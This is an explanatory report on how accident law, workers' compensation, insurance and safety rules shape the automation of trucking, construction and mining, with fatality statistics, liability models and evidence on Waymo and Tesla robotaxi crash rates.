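# Liability, insurance and safety rules in the automation of dangerous jobs

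## Dangerous jobs, accident law and degrees of automation

Truck drivers, construction workers and miners in the United States die on the job at roughly three to eight times the average rate for all workers. Companies now run some trucks, construction machines and mining vehicles with nobody at the controls. How fast this spreads depends on engineering, wages and who pays when someone gets hurt. Courts, insurers and safety agencies together decide who pays, and their decisions can make a machine cheaper or more expensive than the worker it would replace. Most American accident law is state law, so nearly every rule below has an exception in some state.

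### How many die, and how often

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) reports 5,070 deaths from injuries at work that year, or 3.3 for every 100,000 full-time workers. These are the latest figures; the Bureau has scheduled the release of the 2025 census for December 16, 2026. Motor vehicle drivers accounted for 1,018 of the deaths, including 798 drivers of heavy trucks or tractor-trailers. Construction trades workers accounted for another 788, and extraction workers, who drill, blast and dig in mines, quarries and oil fields, accounted for 58.

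The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations* gives both measures for more narrowly defined jobs. Its figures for truck drivers also include drivers who sell goods along a delivery route.

| Occupation | Deaths in 2024 | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 950 | 25.7 |
| Construction laborers | 334 | 15.8 |
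| Roofers | 104 | 48.7 |
| Logging workers | 51 | 110.4 |
| Construction equipment operators | 49 | 11.7 |
| Underground mining machine operators | 12 | 35.6 |

Truck driving ranks first here by number of deaths and fourth by death rate. The count rises with the number of people who do a job, and the rate removes that effect. The rate is the number of deaths per 100,000 full-time workers. Statisticians calculate it by multiplying deaths by 200 million, the hours that 100,000 people work in a year at 2,000 hours each, and dividing by the total hours worked. The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction*, which leaves out homicides and suicides, lists 89 deaths in 1.3 billion hours for mining, a rate of 13.7, and 988 deaths in 22.5 billion hours for construction, a rate of 8.8. An hour in mining was about one and a half times as deadly as an hour in construction, though eleven times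 as many people died in construction. The rate matters to a worker choosing a trade and to an insurer pricing that worker's cover. Estimating how many lives a safer machine could save requires the count as well, which is one reason trucks get so much attention.

Death rates also depend on how workers are grouped. The trade news outlet Construction Dive reports the Bureau's figures for whole industries: 1,034 deaths in construction (9.2 per 100,000), 865 in transportation and warehousing (12.2) and 92 in mining, quarrying and oil and gas extraction (13.8). Industry figures group people by their employer's business, so they mix truckers with warehouse clerks, and the rate for truckers alone is twice as high. In construction, falls, slips and trips killed 389 workers and transportation incidents killed 244, so self-driving machines are relevant to a minority of the industry's deaths.

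The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine regulator, publishes death counts for mines that exclude oil and gas. For 2025, its *Metal/Nonmetal Fatalities for 1900 through 2025* records 25 deaths among 265,965 miners, and its *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* records 8 among 62,246. With numbers this small, one year proves little. By MSHA's count, the fatal-injury rate in coal fell by half between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 because deaths went from 11 to 5. Long-term figures are more informative. In 1931, metal and nonmetal mines lost 225 of 159,007 miners, or about 141 per 100,000. The rate was about 20 in 2000 and about 9 in 2025. MSHA has counted office workers since 1973, which slightly lowers the later rates, but most of the improvement came before any mine ran driverless haul trucks commercially.

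### Who gets hurt

Workplace statistics miss most of the people whom trucks kill. In 2024 crashes involving large trucks killed 5,340 people, according to NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for vehicle safety. Only 920 of them were in the truck. Another 3,753 were in other vehicles, and 667 were on foot, on bicycles or otherwise outside any vehicle. That is nearly five outsiders for every person in a truck. (The 920 do not match the Bureau's count of truck drivers, partly because NHTSA includes passengers and trucks in private use.)

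These numbers don't measure fault. In two-vehicle fatal crashes involving a large truck, the truck's first impact was at its rear in 22 percent of cases, and the other vehicle's was at its rear in 7 percent. Keeping trucks from following too closely would do little to prevent the crashes in which the truck was hit at the rear, which are the larger group.

Building sites and mines are mostly closed to the public, so the people harmed there are mainly workers. Injured employees and injured members of the public go through separate legal systems, and the employer's costs can differ enormously between the two.

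### One crash and its bills

Suppose a driver employed by a freight company is nine hours into a shift, hauling a loaded trailer down an interstate. Traffic ahead slows, the driver brakes a second late, and the truck runs into the back of a car. The driver breaks a hip. The motorist suffers a spinal injury and will never work again.

The driver's claim is the simpler one. Workers' compensation is no-fault insurance that pays injured employees and usually bars them from suing their employer. The company's compensation insurer pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages, even though the driver's own late braking caused the crash. It pays nothing for pain, and state law sets the benefits by formula, so no jury decides what the hip injury is worth. Texas lets private employers opt out of the system, and New York's scaffold law lets many construction workers hurt in falls sue the property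 owner or general contractor. Workers' compensation also doesn't automatically cover the self-employed, who made up 888 of the 5,070 workers killed in 2024 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics census. A trucker who owns the truck and works as a contractor may have no compensation claim.

The motorist does not work for the company and so has to sue. The usual ground is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person or firm would take in that situation. Courts call that level of care the standard of care, and for a trucker it includes leaving more room than a car would need. Loaded tractor-trailers take 20 to 40 percent more distance to stop than cars do, according to *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The motorist's lawyer has to prove both the lapse and its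 link to the injury, and neither looks difficult here.

But few drivers could pay for a lifetime of care, so the motorist will also sue the company. Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for harm its workers cause in the course of their work, so the company pays for the driver's carelessness even if its managers did everything right. The motorist can separately accuse the company of its own negligence, such as skipping maintenance or hiring someone with a terrible record. If the jury finds the company's conduct bad enough, it may add punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The company's liability insurer covers the compensation up to the policy limit, and the company owes the rest. Its premium will probably rise at the next renewal.

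If instead the driver braked in time but a brake valve had left the factory cracked, the case would fall under product liability, a maker's or seller's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product or inadequate warnings. For a manufacturing flaw like the cracked valve, most states apply strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm without proof that anyone was careless, so the valve maker can lose even if it shows that its quality control was spotless. A claim that the valve's design is defective is harder to win, because in many states the injured person must show that a safer, practical design was available, which makes the case much like a negligence case.

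The driver can also bring a product claim over the cracked valve while collecting compensation benefits, because the bar on suing one's employer does not protect the valve maker. If the claim succeeds, the compensation insurer can usually recover from the award what it has paid in benefits.

Suppose instead that the motorist cut in front of the truck and stopped suddenly. Most states would reduce the motorist's award in proportion to their share of the fault, and many would award nothing if that share exceeded a set limit. The driver could sue the motorist, and workers' compensation would pay for the driver's hip as before.

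Safety agencies, by contrast, set rules in advance and can penalize a violation that injured nobody. MSHA issued 35,016 citations and orders at coal mines in fiscal 2025, about forty per mine, in a year with five deaths. Truckers may drive for at most 11 hours at a stretch, though IIHS cites surveys in which many drivers exceed that limit. If the driver in the example had been in the thirteenth hour of driving, regulators could penalize the company, and the motorist's lawyer would show the jury the driving log. In many states, breaking a safety rule is nearly enough to prove negligence, but following the rules offers only limited protection, because a court can still find that a reasonable firm would have done more.

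### Levels of automation

The discussion so far has assumed a human driver. When software does some of the work, whether a human is still driving depends on where the software falls on a scale from SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts features for road vehicles by how much of the driving they perform.

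| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, continuously | Drives |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed at the same time | Drives, and watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Nothing; the seat may be empty |
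| 5 | Does all the driving, everywhere and in all conditions | Nothing; the seat may be empty |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance features, which help with steering or braking while a human remains responsible for driving. NHTSA describes the driver as "fully responsible" at every level up to 2. From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving within set conditions, with no human watching the road. The Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* tells motorists that they are not driving when such a feature is engaged, even if they are sitting in the driver's seat. Level 5 is so far mostly a label for the end of the scale. *Level 3 Automation Is Here*, from the transport consultancy Kittelson, notes some debate over whether Level 5 is possible at all.

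An automation level describes a vehicle only while the relevant feature is in use. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, says a car with a Level 3 feature operates as an automated vehicle when that feature is engaged. By the same logic, a truck can operate at Level 4 on the highway and at Level 0 an hour later, when a person drives it in the depot yard.

Collision avoidance systems, which warn a driver of a likely crash or brake automatically, do not raise a vehicle's level of automation. SAE International leaves pure warnings out of its taxonomy because they do not change the driver's role, and it classes momentary braking alone as Level 0. An argument that a machine is safer than a person should therefore also compare the machine with a driver who has these systems, since an employer can install them and keep the driver.

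SAE's scale is an engineering classification and doesn't bind courts, but the line between Levels 2 and 3 marks the point where the human driver, the usual defendant, starts to disappear. If the truck in the invented crash had a Level 2 feature switched on, the employee in the cab was still the driver. The motorist would sue the driver and the company as before, perhaps adding a product claim if the feature misbehaved. With a Level 4 system and an empty cab, nobody in the truck breaks a hip, so there is no compensation claim. The motorist's spine is just as badly hurt, but ordinary vicarious liability doesn't apply because no employee was careless. Unless a statute names someone else as the driver, the motorist has to show that the system was defective or that the company itself was negligent, for instance by sending the truck out in weather the system could not handle. Much of the cost of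 the crash then shifts toward the maker, along with much of the incentive to prevent the next one.

Liability is hard to assign at Level 3, where the system drives but can ask the person in the seat to take over. If the system asked for help four seconds before an impact, while the person was reading as the feature allowed, the vehicle's data may establish exactly when control changed hands. A jury would still have to decide whether four seconds was enough time to respond.

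### Two pressures

Liability might hold automation back. The cost of truck crashes now falls on thousands of freight companies and their insurers. A firm that supplies the driving system for a whole fleet could face a large part of that cost alone. It might therefore delay or withdraw the system, even if it crashes less often than human drivers.

Accident law might also push human workers out. If driverless trucks prove safer, a company that keeps sending tired drivers onto the interstate could pay higher premiums and lose larger verdicts. Eventually a motorist's lawyer might argue that using a human driver was itself negligent. Workers' compensation weakens this pressure when the victims are the company's own employees, because it limits what the employer owes them. The pressure is therefore likely to be strongest on highways, where most of the people killed don't work for the company, and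 weaker in mines.

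## Who pays for accidents and why it affects automation

An employer deciding whether to replace a driver with a machine compares the cost of the driver and an ordinary vehicle with the cost of an automated vehicle and the staff who look after it. Each total includes only the accident costs that the employer must pay, not those that fall on other people. Suppose that, before accident costs, a machine costs $10,000 a year more than a driver, and that it prevents $15,000 of harm a year. Society is better off if the employer buys it. But if the employer pays for only $6,000 of that harm, while injured people, health insurers and taxpayers absorb the rest, keeping the driver is cheaper for the employer.

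The vehicle's manufacturer makes a similar comparison, but automation changes its accident costs far more. Manufacturers pay for few crashes today because drivers cause most of them. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, driver factors were the primary cause of 5,096 and vehicle problems of 130 (cited in Marchant and Lindor, *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, 2012). Bryant Walker Smith found a product liability claim in about 6 percent of motor vehicle injury verdicts in a commercial database (*Automated Driving and Product Liability*, 2017).

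### An invented example

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 trucks, each driven 100,000 miles a year by human drivers, causes 100 crashes a year at $100,000 each. The truck maker pays 5 percent of the cost, because of occasional defects such as a bad brake or a badly placed fuel tank. If the maker automates the trucks, crashes fall to 20 a year, but the maker pays for all of them because there is no driver to blame.

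| Invented figures, per year | Human drivers | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 100 | 20 |
| Total harm | $10 million | $2 million |
| Maker's share | 5% | 100% |
| Maker pays | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Everyone else pays | $9.5 million | $0 |

The safer truck reduces total harm by $8 million but quadruples its maker's liability, so a maker that considered only its liability would not build it.

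The maker's bill grows because its share of the costs rises twentyfold while crashes fall only fivefold. To keep the bill at $0.5 million, automation would have to cut crashes from 100 to 5. Even if courts held the maker responsible for only half of the 20 remaining crashes, it would pay $1 million, twice what it paid before.

### Passing the cost on

The maker can charge more to cover the extra $1.5 million a year it needs, which comes to $1,500 per truck or 1.5 cents per mile. Whether freight companies will pay that depends on how much of the old $9.5 million they were paying. If they were paying $6 million, mostly through insurance premiums, they save a net $4.5 million after paying the maker. If they were paying only $1 million, they end up $0.5 million worse off and will refuse unless savings on wages make up the difference. The people who bore the other $8.5 million save all of it,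 but they aren't buying trucks and can't contribute to the price.

Private motoring looks more like the second case. When Smith was writing, most states required drivers to carry only $25,000 of liability cover per death, while a death cost society about $9 million on average. The median American household had a net worth of $69,000 in 2011, so suing the driver for the rest was often pointless. Drivers who could never have paid for a death therefore save nothing on damages that would offset the price of a more expensive car.

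Moving liability to a company with money can also increase the total that victims collect. Until Congress ended this in 2005, about a dozen states held car rental firms liable for their customers' careless driving. Industry representatives told Congress that this cost the firms more than $100 million a year, and Smith infers that victims probably could not have collected that money from the drivers. The industry was lobbying for relief, so the figure may be too high.

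Marchant and Lindor argue that consumers undervalue products that reduce future risks, so a maker that adds its liability costs to the price will sell fewer safe vehicles than it should. A maker that sells a vehicle outright also has to guess at years of future claims on the day of sale, whereas one that charges by the month or mile can adjust the fee as claims come in.

Smith estimated how large these charges might be if every American car were automated. He assumed that crashes would cost $975 billion a year without automation, and that the automated driving industry would pay 54 percent of whatever crash costs remained. He then spread the industry's share over 17.5 million new vehicles a year, 260 million vehicles on the road or 3.15 trillion miles.

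| Fall in crash costs | Added to each new vehicle's price | Or fee per vehicle per year | Or fee per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $2,000 | $0.17 |
| 20% | $24,000 | $1,600 | $0.13 |
| 50% | $15,000 | $1,000 | $0.08 |
| 80% | $6,000 | $400 | $0.03 |

Each row shows one liability total collected in three ways. The sale price looks alarming because one year's buyers cover the crashes of the whole fleet. The yearly fee looks much less alarming because car insurance then averaged somewhere between $840 and $1,200 a year, and an automated fleet would need less of it. The table's figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Smith calls the 54 percent share essentially arbitrary. Private insurers now cover that share of economic losses, but the table applies it to a larger total that also puts a price on lost life and lost quality of life. With economic losses alone, every number in the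 table would be about a third as large.

### Would liability keep safer vehicles off the road?

Marchant and Lindor expected a maker's natural defense, that its automated vehicles crash less often than human drivers do, to fail in most design cases. Design claims compare the vehicle with a safer version of itself, and after a crash the missing change looks cheap next to a severe injury. Makers can usually design for the situations they foresee, so most of the remaining crashes will come from situations they didn't foresee. For nearly all of those, an expert witness can point to an adjustment that would have helped.

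The main precedent cited involves General Motors pickups with fuel tanks mounted outside the frame. Plaintiffs argued that the placement caused fires in side impacts, and the company answered that the trucks were at least as safe overall as most vehicles on the road. A Georgia jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1994. In suits over all-terrain vehicles, judges have generally kept makers from telling juries that other recreational vehicles are more dangerous, unless the plaintiff brought up risk statistics first. These cases are good evidence that overall safety is a weak defense, but weaker evidence that liability would stop deployment, since no automated vehicle was yet on sale and nobody knew how often one would fail.

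Smith accepts much of this but reaches a calmer conclusion: makers will probably bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie", and existing product liability law is probably compatible with automated driving. Makers' share of liability could even exceed their vehicles' real contribution to crashes. In one example, a careless driver runs a stop sign and hits a car that has the right of way. If a person was driving the second car responsibly, that person owes nothing. If software was driving it, the injured passengers can argue that the system should have predicted the violation and swerved, and they have a strong reason to do so because the first driver has little insurance.

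Smith considers it unclear whether makers' total bill will rise or fall. In the invented example it quadruples because the maker's share goes from 5 to 100 percent, but both numbers could be wrong. The 100 percent could be too high because product cases are expensive to bring and hard to win. In Smith's data, defendants won 53 percent of verdicts in motor vehicle product cases and 35 percent in ordinary negligence cases. When plaintiffs did win, the median award was $2 million in product cases and $30,000 in negligence cases, perhaps because few lawyers will take a small claim against a carmaker. Many minor crashes might therefore never cost the maker anything. The maker's 5 percent share could grow if juries start to treat conventional vehicles without automatic braking as defective. Using a human driver would also cost more if courts began to hold people to the standard of safer computers.

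The two sides disagree mostly about whether makers can recover accident costs from buyers. Marchant and Lindor's argument is about shortsighted consumers, so it is less persuasive for freight companies, which budget for insurance and would notice a lower premium. Smith is more hopeful about services such as driverless taxis, whose customers don't have to buy the vehicle.

Uncertainty about liability costs is a separate problem, and the worry about hindsight is more convincing here. A maker can include a large but predictable cost in its price. If it can't predict the cost, it may wait or charge enough to cover the worst case, and insurers may refuse to insure it. Legislatures could respond by limiting liability, but Marchant and Lindor concede that this would also weaken makers' incentive to keep improving their systems.

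### Talley's model of careful people and designed machines

Several scholars have tried to work out mathematically which liability rule would give everyone the right incentives. Talley's *Automatorts* (2019), an unfinished discussion draft, begins with the standard economic model of an accident. A driver and a possible victim, such as a cyclist, each decide how much care to take. Care is costly, but it lowers the probability *p* of an accident that would do harm *H*. The best outcome minimizes expected harm, *p* × *H*, plus what both people spend on care.

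Drivers take no care if they never have to pay for accidents, and cyclists take none if drivers always have to pay, because compensation in the model fully makes up for their losses. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay only if they failed to take the required care. They therefore take that care to avoid liability, and cyclists are careful too because they bear the losses from accidents that still happen.

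Software can't decide to be more careful in the moment, so Talley replaces the driver's care with the maker's choice of what fraction of all possible traffic situations the vehicle is designed to handle. In this model, the vehicle never crashes in those situations and does nothing to avoid a crash in any others. Each extension of the range costs more than the last, so the maker should stop when the cost of extending it further would equal the resulting savings on accidents and cyclists' precautions. A court then has to decide whether the design covered enough situations, which is a product liability question.

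In this model, automation can raise the total cost to society. Suppose an encounter that an automated vehicle cannot handle costs four times as much, in harm and precautions, as an encounter between a cyclist and a human driver. Automated vehicles that handle less than three-quarters of situations would then cost society more than the drivers they replaced.

A negligence rule for design can also fail, because a maker that falls short of the standard pays for injuries but not for the extra care that cyclists must take around its vehicles. Missing the standard may therefore be cheaper for the maker than meeting it. Talley proposes increasing damages by the cost of the cyclist's care divided by the probability of an accident. If that care costs 10 cents per encounter and one encounter in 100,000 ends in a crash, damages go up by $10,000. With this adjustment, a negligence rule gives both sides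 the right incentives, and so does strict liability if the maker can avoid it by proving that the victim was careless.

Talley also argues that strict liability would discourage people from adopting automated vehicles. A careful human driver pays nothing for an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented, while the adopter of an automated vehicle would pay even if the vehicle was reasonably designed. This is similar to the problem in the invented example. The argument is plausible, but Talley does not derive it from the model, which fixes the share of automated vehicles in advance and so leaves out the choice between a human driver and a machine.

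The other results depend on courts knowing the ideal levels of care and design. The main version of the model also assumes that cyclists can recognize an automated vehicle and tell whether it can handle the situation. Without that assumption, the ideal levels of care and design change, but negligence-type rules can still work. Talley also treats the vehicle's maker and owner as one party, so the model doesn't address whether one passes costs on to the other. A follow-up paper, *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019), separates the manufacturer from road users and models how the manufacturer chooses safety specifications as the market grows.

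### Guerra and Pi on partial adoption and leftover accidents

Guerra and Pi (2015) argue in *Tort Law for Robots* that the best liability rule depends on how far a technology has spread. They recommend a "tailored negligence standard" during what they call the adoption phase, when some people still use the older technology. They find that this standard gives people the right incentives to be careful but doesn't limit how much they use the technology. A driver who meets the standard owes no damages for the extra crashes that come from driving twice as far. Their model assumes that only one side can prevent the accident, so the result doesn't cover accidents that the other side, such as a careless cyclist, could also have prevented.

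Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) later proposed a different rule, manufacturer residual liability, in *Liability for robots II*. *Robotic Torts* (Guerra, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) restates it. If only the machine's operator was careless, the operator pays. If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the maker pays, whether or not the machine had a defect.

Liability is meant to make safety research worthwhile for the maker. In the model, doubling research spending *r* halves expected accident costs. If those costs are *A* when the maker spends one unit on research, its expected total cost is *r* + *A*/*r*, which is lowest when *r* is the square root of *A*. If *A* is 100, the maker spends 10 on research and expects to pay 10 for accidents, for a total of 20. Spending either 5 or 20 on research would raise the total to 25. A maker that never paid for accidents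 would not have this reason to spend on safety.

Careful operators don't pay for accidents under this rule, so they would run their machines too much. Guerra and colleagues show that a fee per mile can correct this if it equals the expected accident cost of that mile. The maker still has a reason to improve safety, because it can charge a lower fee for a safer machine and attract more customers. The argument assumes that the market is competitive and that the maker can measure use. It also leaves out pedestrians and other motorists, who have no contract with the maker and pay no fee.

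This is a good theoretical argument that makers can pass liability on, but it covers only part of the choice employers face. The customers in the model choose between older and newer robots, so safe robots should outsell dangerous ones. The model does not address whether safe robots would displace human drivers, whose employers pay only for crashes caused by someone's carelessness.

Guerra and colleagues also assume that a human operator keeps some control. With no operator, their rule becomes strict liability for the maker, with a defense if the victim was careless. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that once every vehicle drives itself, accident risks would be about the same under ordinary strict liability for makers as under no liability. Shavell would keep strict liability but send the damages to the state. Guerra and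 colleagues object that victims who can't collect anything have little reason to sue.

A proposal that the Cato Institute published in 2019 would make automakers pay for the crashes of all cars, including those that people drive. The truck maker in the invented example would then owe $10 million a year with human drivers and $2 million with automation, so building the safer truck would save it $8 million a year.

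## Evidence on the safety of automated driving

In the invented example, automation cut crashes from 100 to 20 a year, and the example's other results depended on that drop. For real vehicles, the best evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo publishes both its mileage and its crashes, and compares its cars with human drivers in the same places. Its latest figures run through June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

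| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury, motorcycle crash | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Waymo gives the top three rows as percentages and differences, so the counts are calculated from these and could be off by one. An injury counts whether the person was inside or outside the Waymo car, no matter who caused the crash.

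The estimate for serious crashes is uncertain because the fleet had only three. By the standard method for rare events, the underlying average could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. The range for all injuries is narrower, about 79 to 85 percent. These ranges account only for chance, and a bigger concern is that the human figure could be wrong.

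### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate a benchmark crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven little. They then weight the human crash rate by where Waymo's cars drive, so a dense district with a tenth of Waymo's miles gets a tenth of the weight in the benchmark. This adjustment matters because crash rates vary widely by place. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, presents an earlier version of the analysis covering 56.7 million miles.

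The robotaxi and human crash rates both count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's record with the rate of one per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as a human driver with the same record.

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, while a federal order requires operators of automated vehicles to report even fairly minor ones. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. The estimate is national, and reporting varies between cities, but without the adjustment Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates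 its advantage there.

The human drivers in the benchmark drove in the same sunny weather in Phoenix, so easy weather is only a limited problem for the comparison. But none of the five areas gets much snow, so the results provide little evidence about driving in winter in a city like Minneapolis. The benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day, and people crash more late at night.

For an employer, the more serious objection is that the benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic braking. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know how robotaxis affect safety on its streets, but a company replacing a sober professional in a new vehicle should expect a smaller gain. Waymo can't compare its cars with sober drivers alone, because nobody collects data on how many miles sober drivers cover.

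Robotaxis are also often empty, an advantage unrelated to driving skill. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal crash reports from all operators of automated vehicles with a national sample of human crashes. Among fairly severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those with a driverless car and 66 percent of those with a human driver. The driverless figure rose to 44 percent when only cars with passengers were counted, so empty seats explained about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo's answer is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell, by 82 percent. This is a good answer, and an empty cab benefits an employer in any case.

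### An outside check

Waymo's own staff produced these comparisons, but IIHS has tested the claim separately. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, then judged from each remaining report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard, and Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of them in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's 68 percent lower. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo reports over a much longer distance.

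The results vary by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, on a small sample. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. San Francisco matters because it accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts. Even if that benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75 percent.

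IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on the operators for descriptions of the crashes, which can be misleading. Jang used a language model to read the descriptions, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. The operator's description omitted the injury in at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury. IIHS may therefore have missed some crashes that belonged in its count. Waymo's injury and airbag totals are less exposed to this problem because they come mainly from separate fields in the federal form.

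In many of the remaining crashes, another driver ran into the robotaxi, sometimes while it was waiting at a light. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. Across all operators, Jang found that automated cars struck another vehicle in about 12 severe rear-end crashes for every 100 in which they were struck. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

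Robotaxis are rear-ended at a lower rate overall, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that they get hit because they brake abruptly, though abrupt braking may well explain particular crashes. Front-to-rear crashes are still Waymo's weakest category, with a reduction of only 48 percent, and they account for 88 of its 183 injury crashes. Most of them should cost a robotaxi company little, because the driver behind usually pays.

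### Insurance claims

Liability claims are a more useful measure for employers and insurers because they count how often somebody demands money from the vehicle's side. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo's vehicles with a human baseline adjusted for zip code. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims.

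The larger follow-up, which Waymo (2024) announced that December, covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Property damage claims were 88 percent lower than for human drivers and bodily injury claims 92 percent lower. These percentages are based on only nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had 78, and two injury claims, where they would have had 26. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 72 to 99 percent, and injury claims can take years to arrive.

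Swiss Re and Waymo also used a tougher baseline of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, with features such as automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars closed very little of the gap. This is the most useful result for an employer who could buy better vehicles and keep the drivers, although the baseline drivers were ordinary motorists, not professionals.

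The study is old for this field and covers less than a tenth of Waymo's current mileage, but no larger claims study seems to have replaced it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a June 2026 paper on how insurers could set premiums when automated vehicles move into new conditions, still cites its figure of 25.3 million miles.

### Why deaths take so long to measure

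Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and roughly 42,500 people died on the roads, or one for every 75 million miles. If a new fleet has the same death rate as human drivers, *r* per mile, its chance of covering *m* miles without a death is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5 percent when *rm* is about 3. A fleet therefore needs about 3/*r* miles without a death to show, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. The same formula works for injuries, with *r* as the human injury rate from Waymo's benchmarks.

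| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0133 | 226 million |

Showing that an automated fleet causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers takes nearly 300 times the distance needed to show the same for injuries. The fleet would have to drive 226 million miles without a death, or about 357 million with one. Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would average one death every 377 million miles, so it might well have one before reaching 226 million.

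This calculation is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and a proper comparison would count vehicles in fatal crashes on the streets where the fleet drives. But the scale is right, and it explains why Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately. The company considers its mileage still too low for a statistically meaningful result on deaths alone.

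Serious injuries are a reasonable stand-in for deaths, since a system that avoids violent crashes should avoid most deadly ones. Injury rates could still be misleading if the software had a rare but unusually lethal failure. An insurer has to worry about such a failure because one death can cost more than hundreds of minor collisions.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. The fleet had 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the rate at one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles driven, and calculated that human drivers were four times safer by Tesla's own metrics. But federal reports on automated vehicles include minor bumps that human drivers would never report, so the true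 gap is unclear.

Tesla started removing the monitors in January 2026. In July its AI chief said the cars had covered more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). This is weak evidence of safety, even if "notable" means any injury. At Waymo's human benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none 29 percent of the time.

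A newsletter critical of Tesla concluded the opposite in November. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, or about 12 per million. This rate isn't directly comparable to the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study, which covers only crashes reported to police. If 22 percent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to be reported to police, as in the IIHS sample, its rate would be about 2.6. The right share is probably higher, since NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage in 2025. Tesla's robotaxis could plausibly be safer or less safe than human drivers on these numbers.

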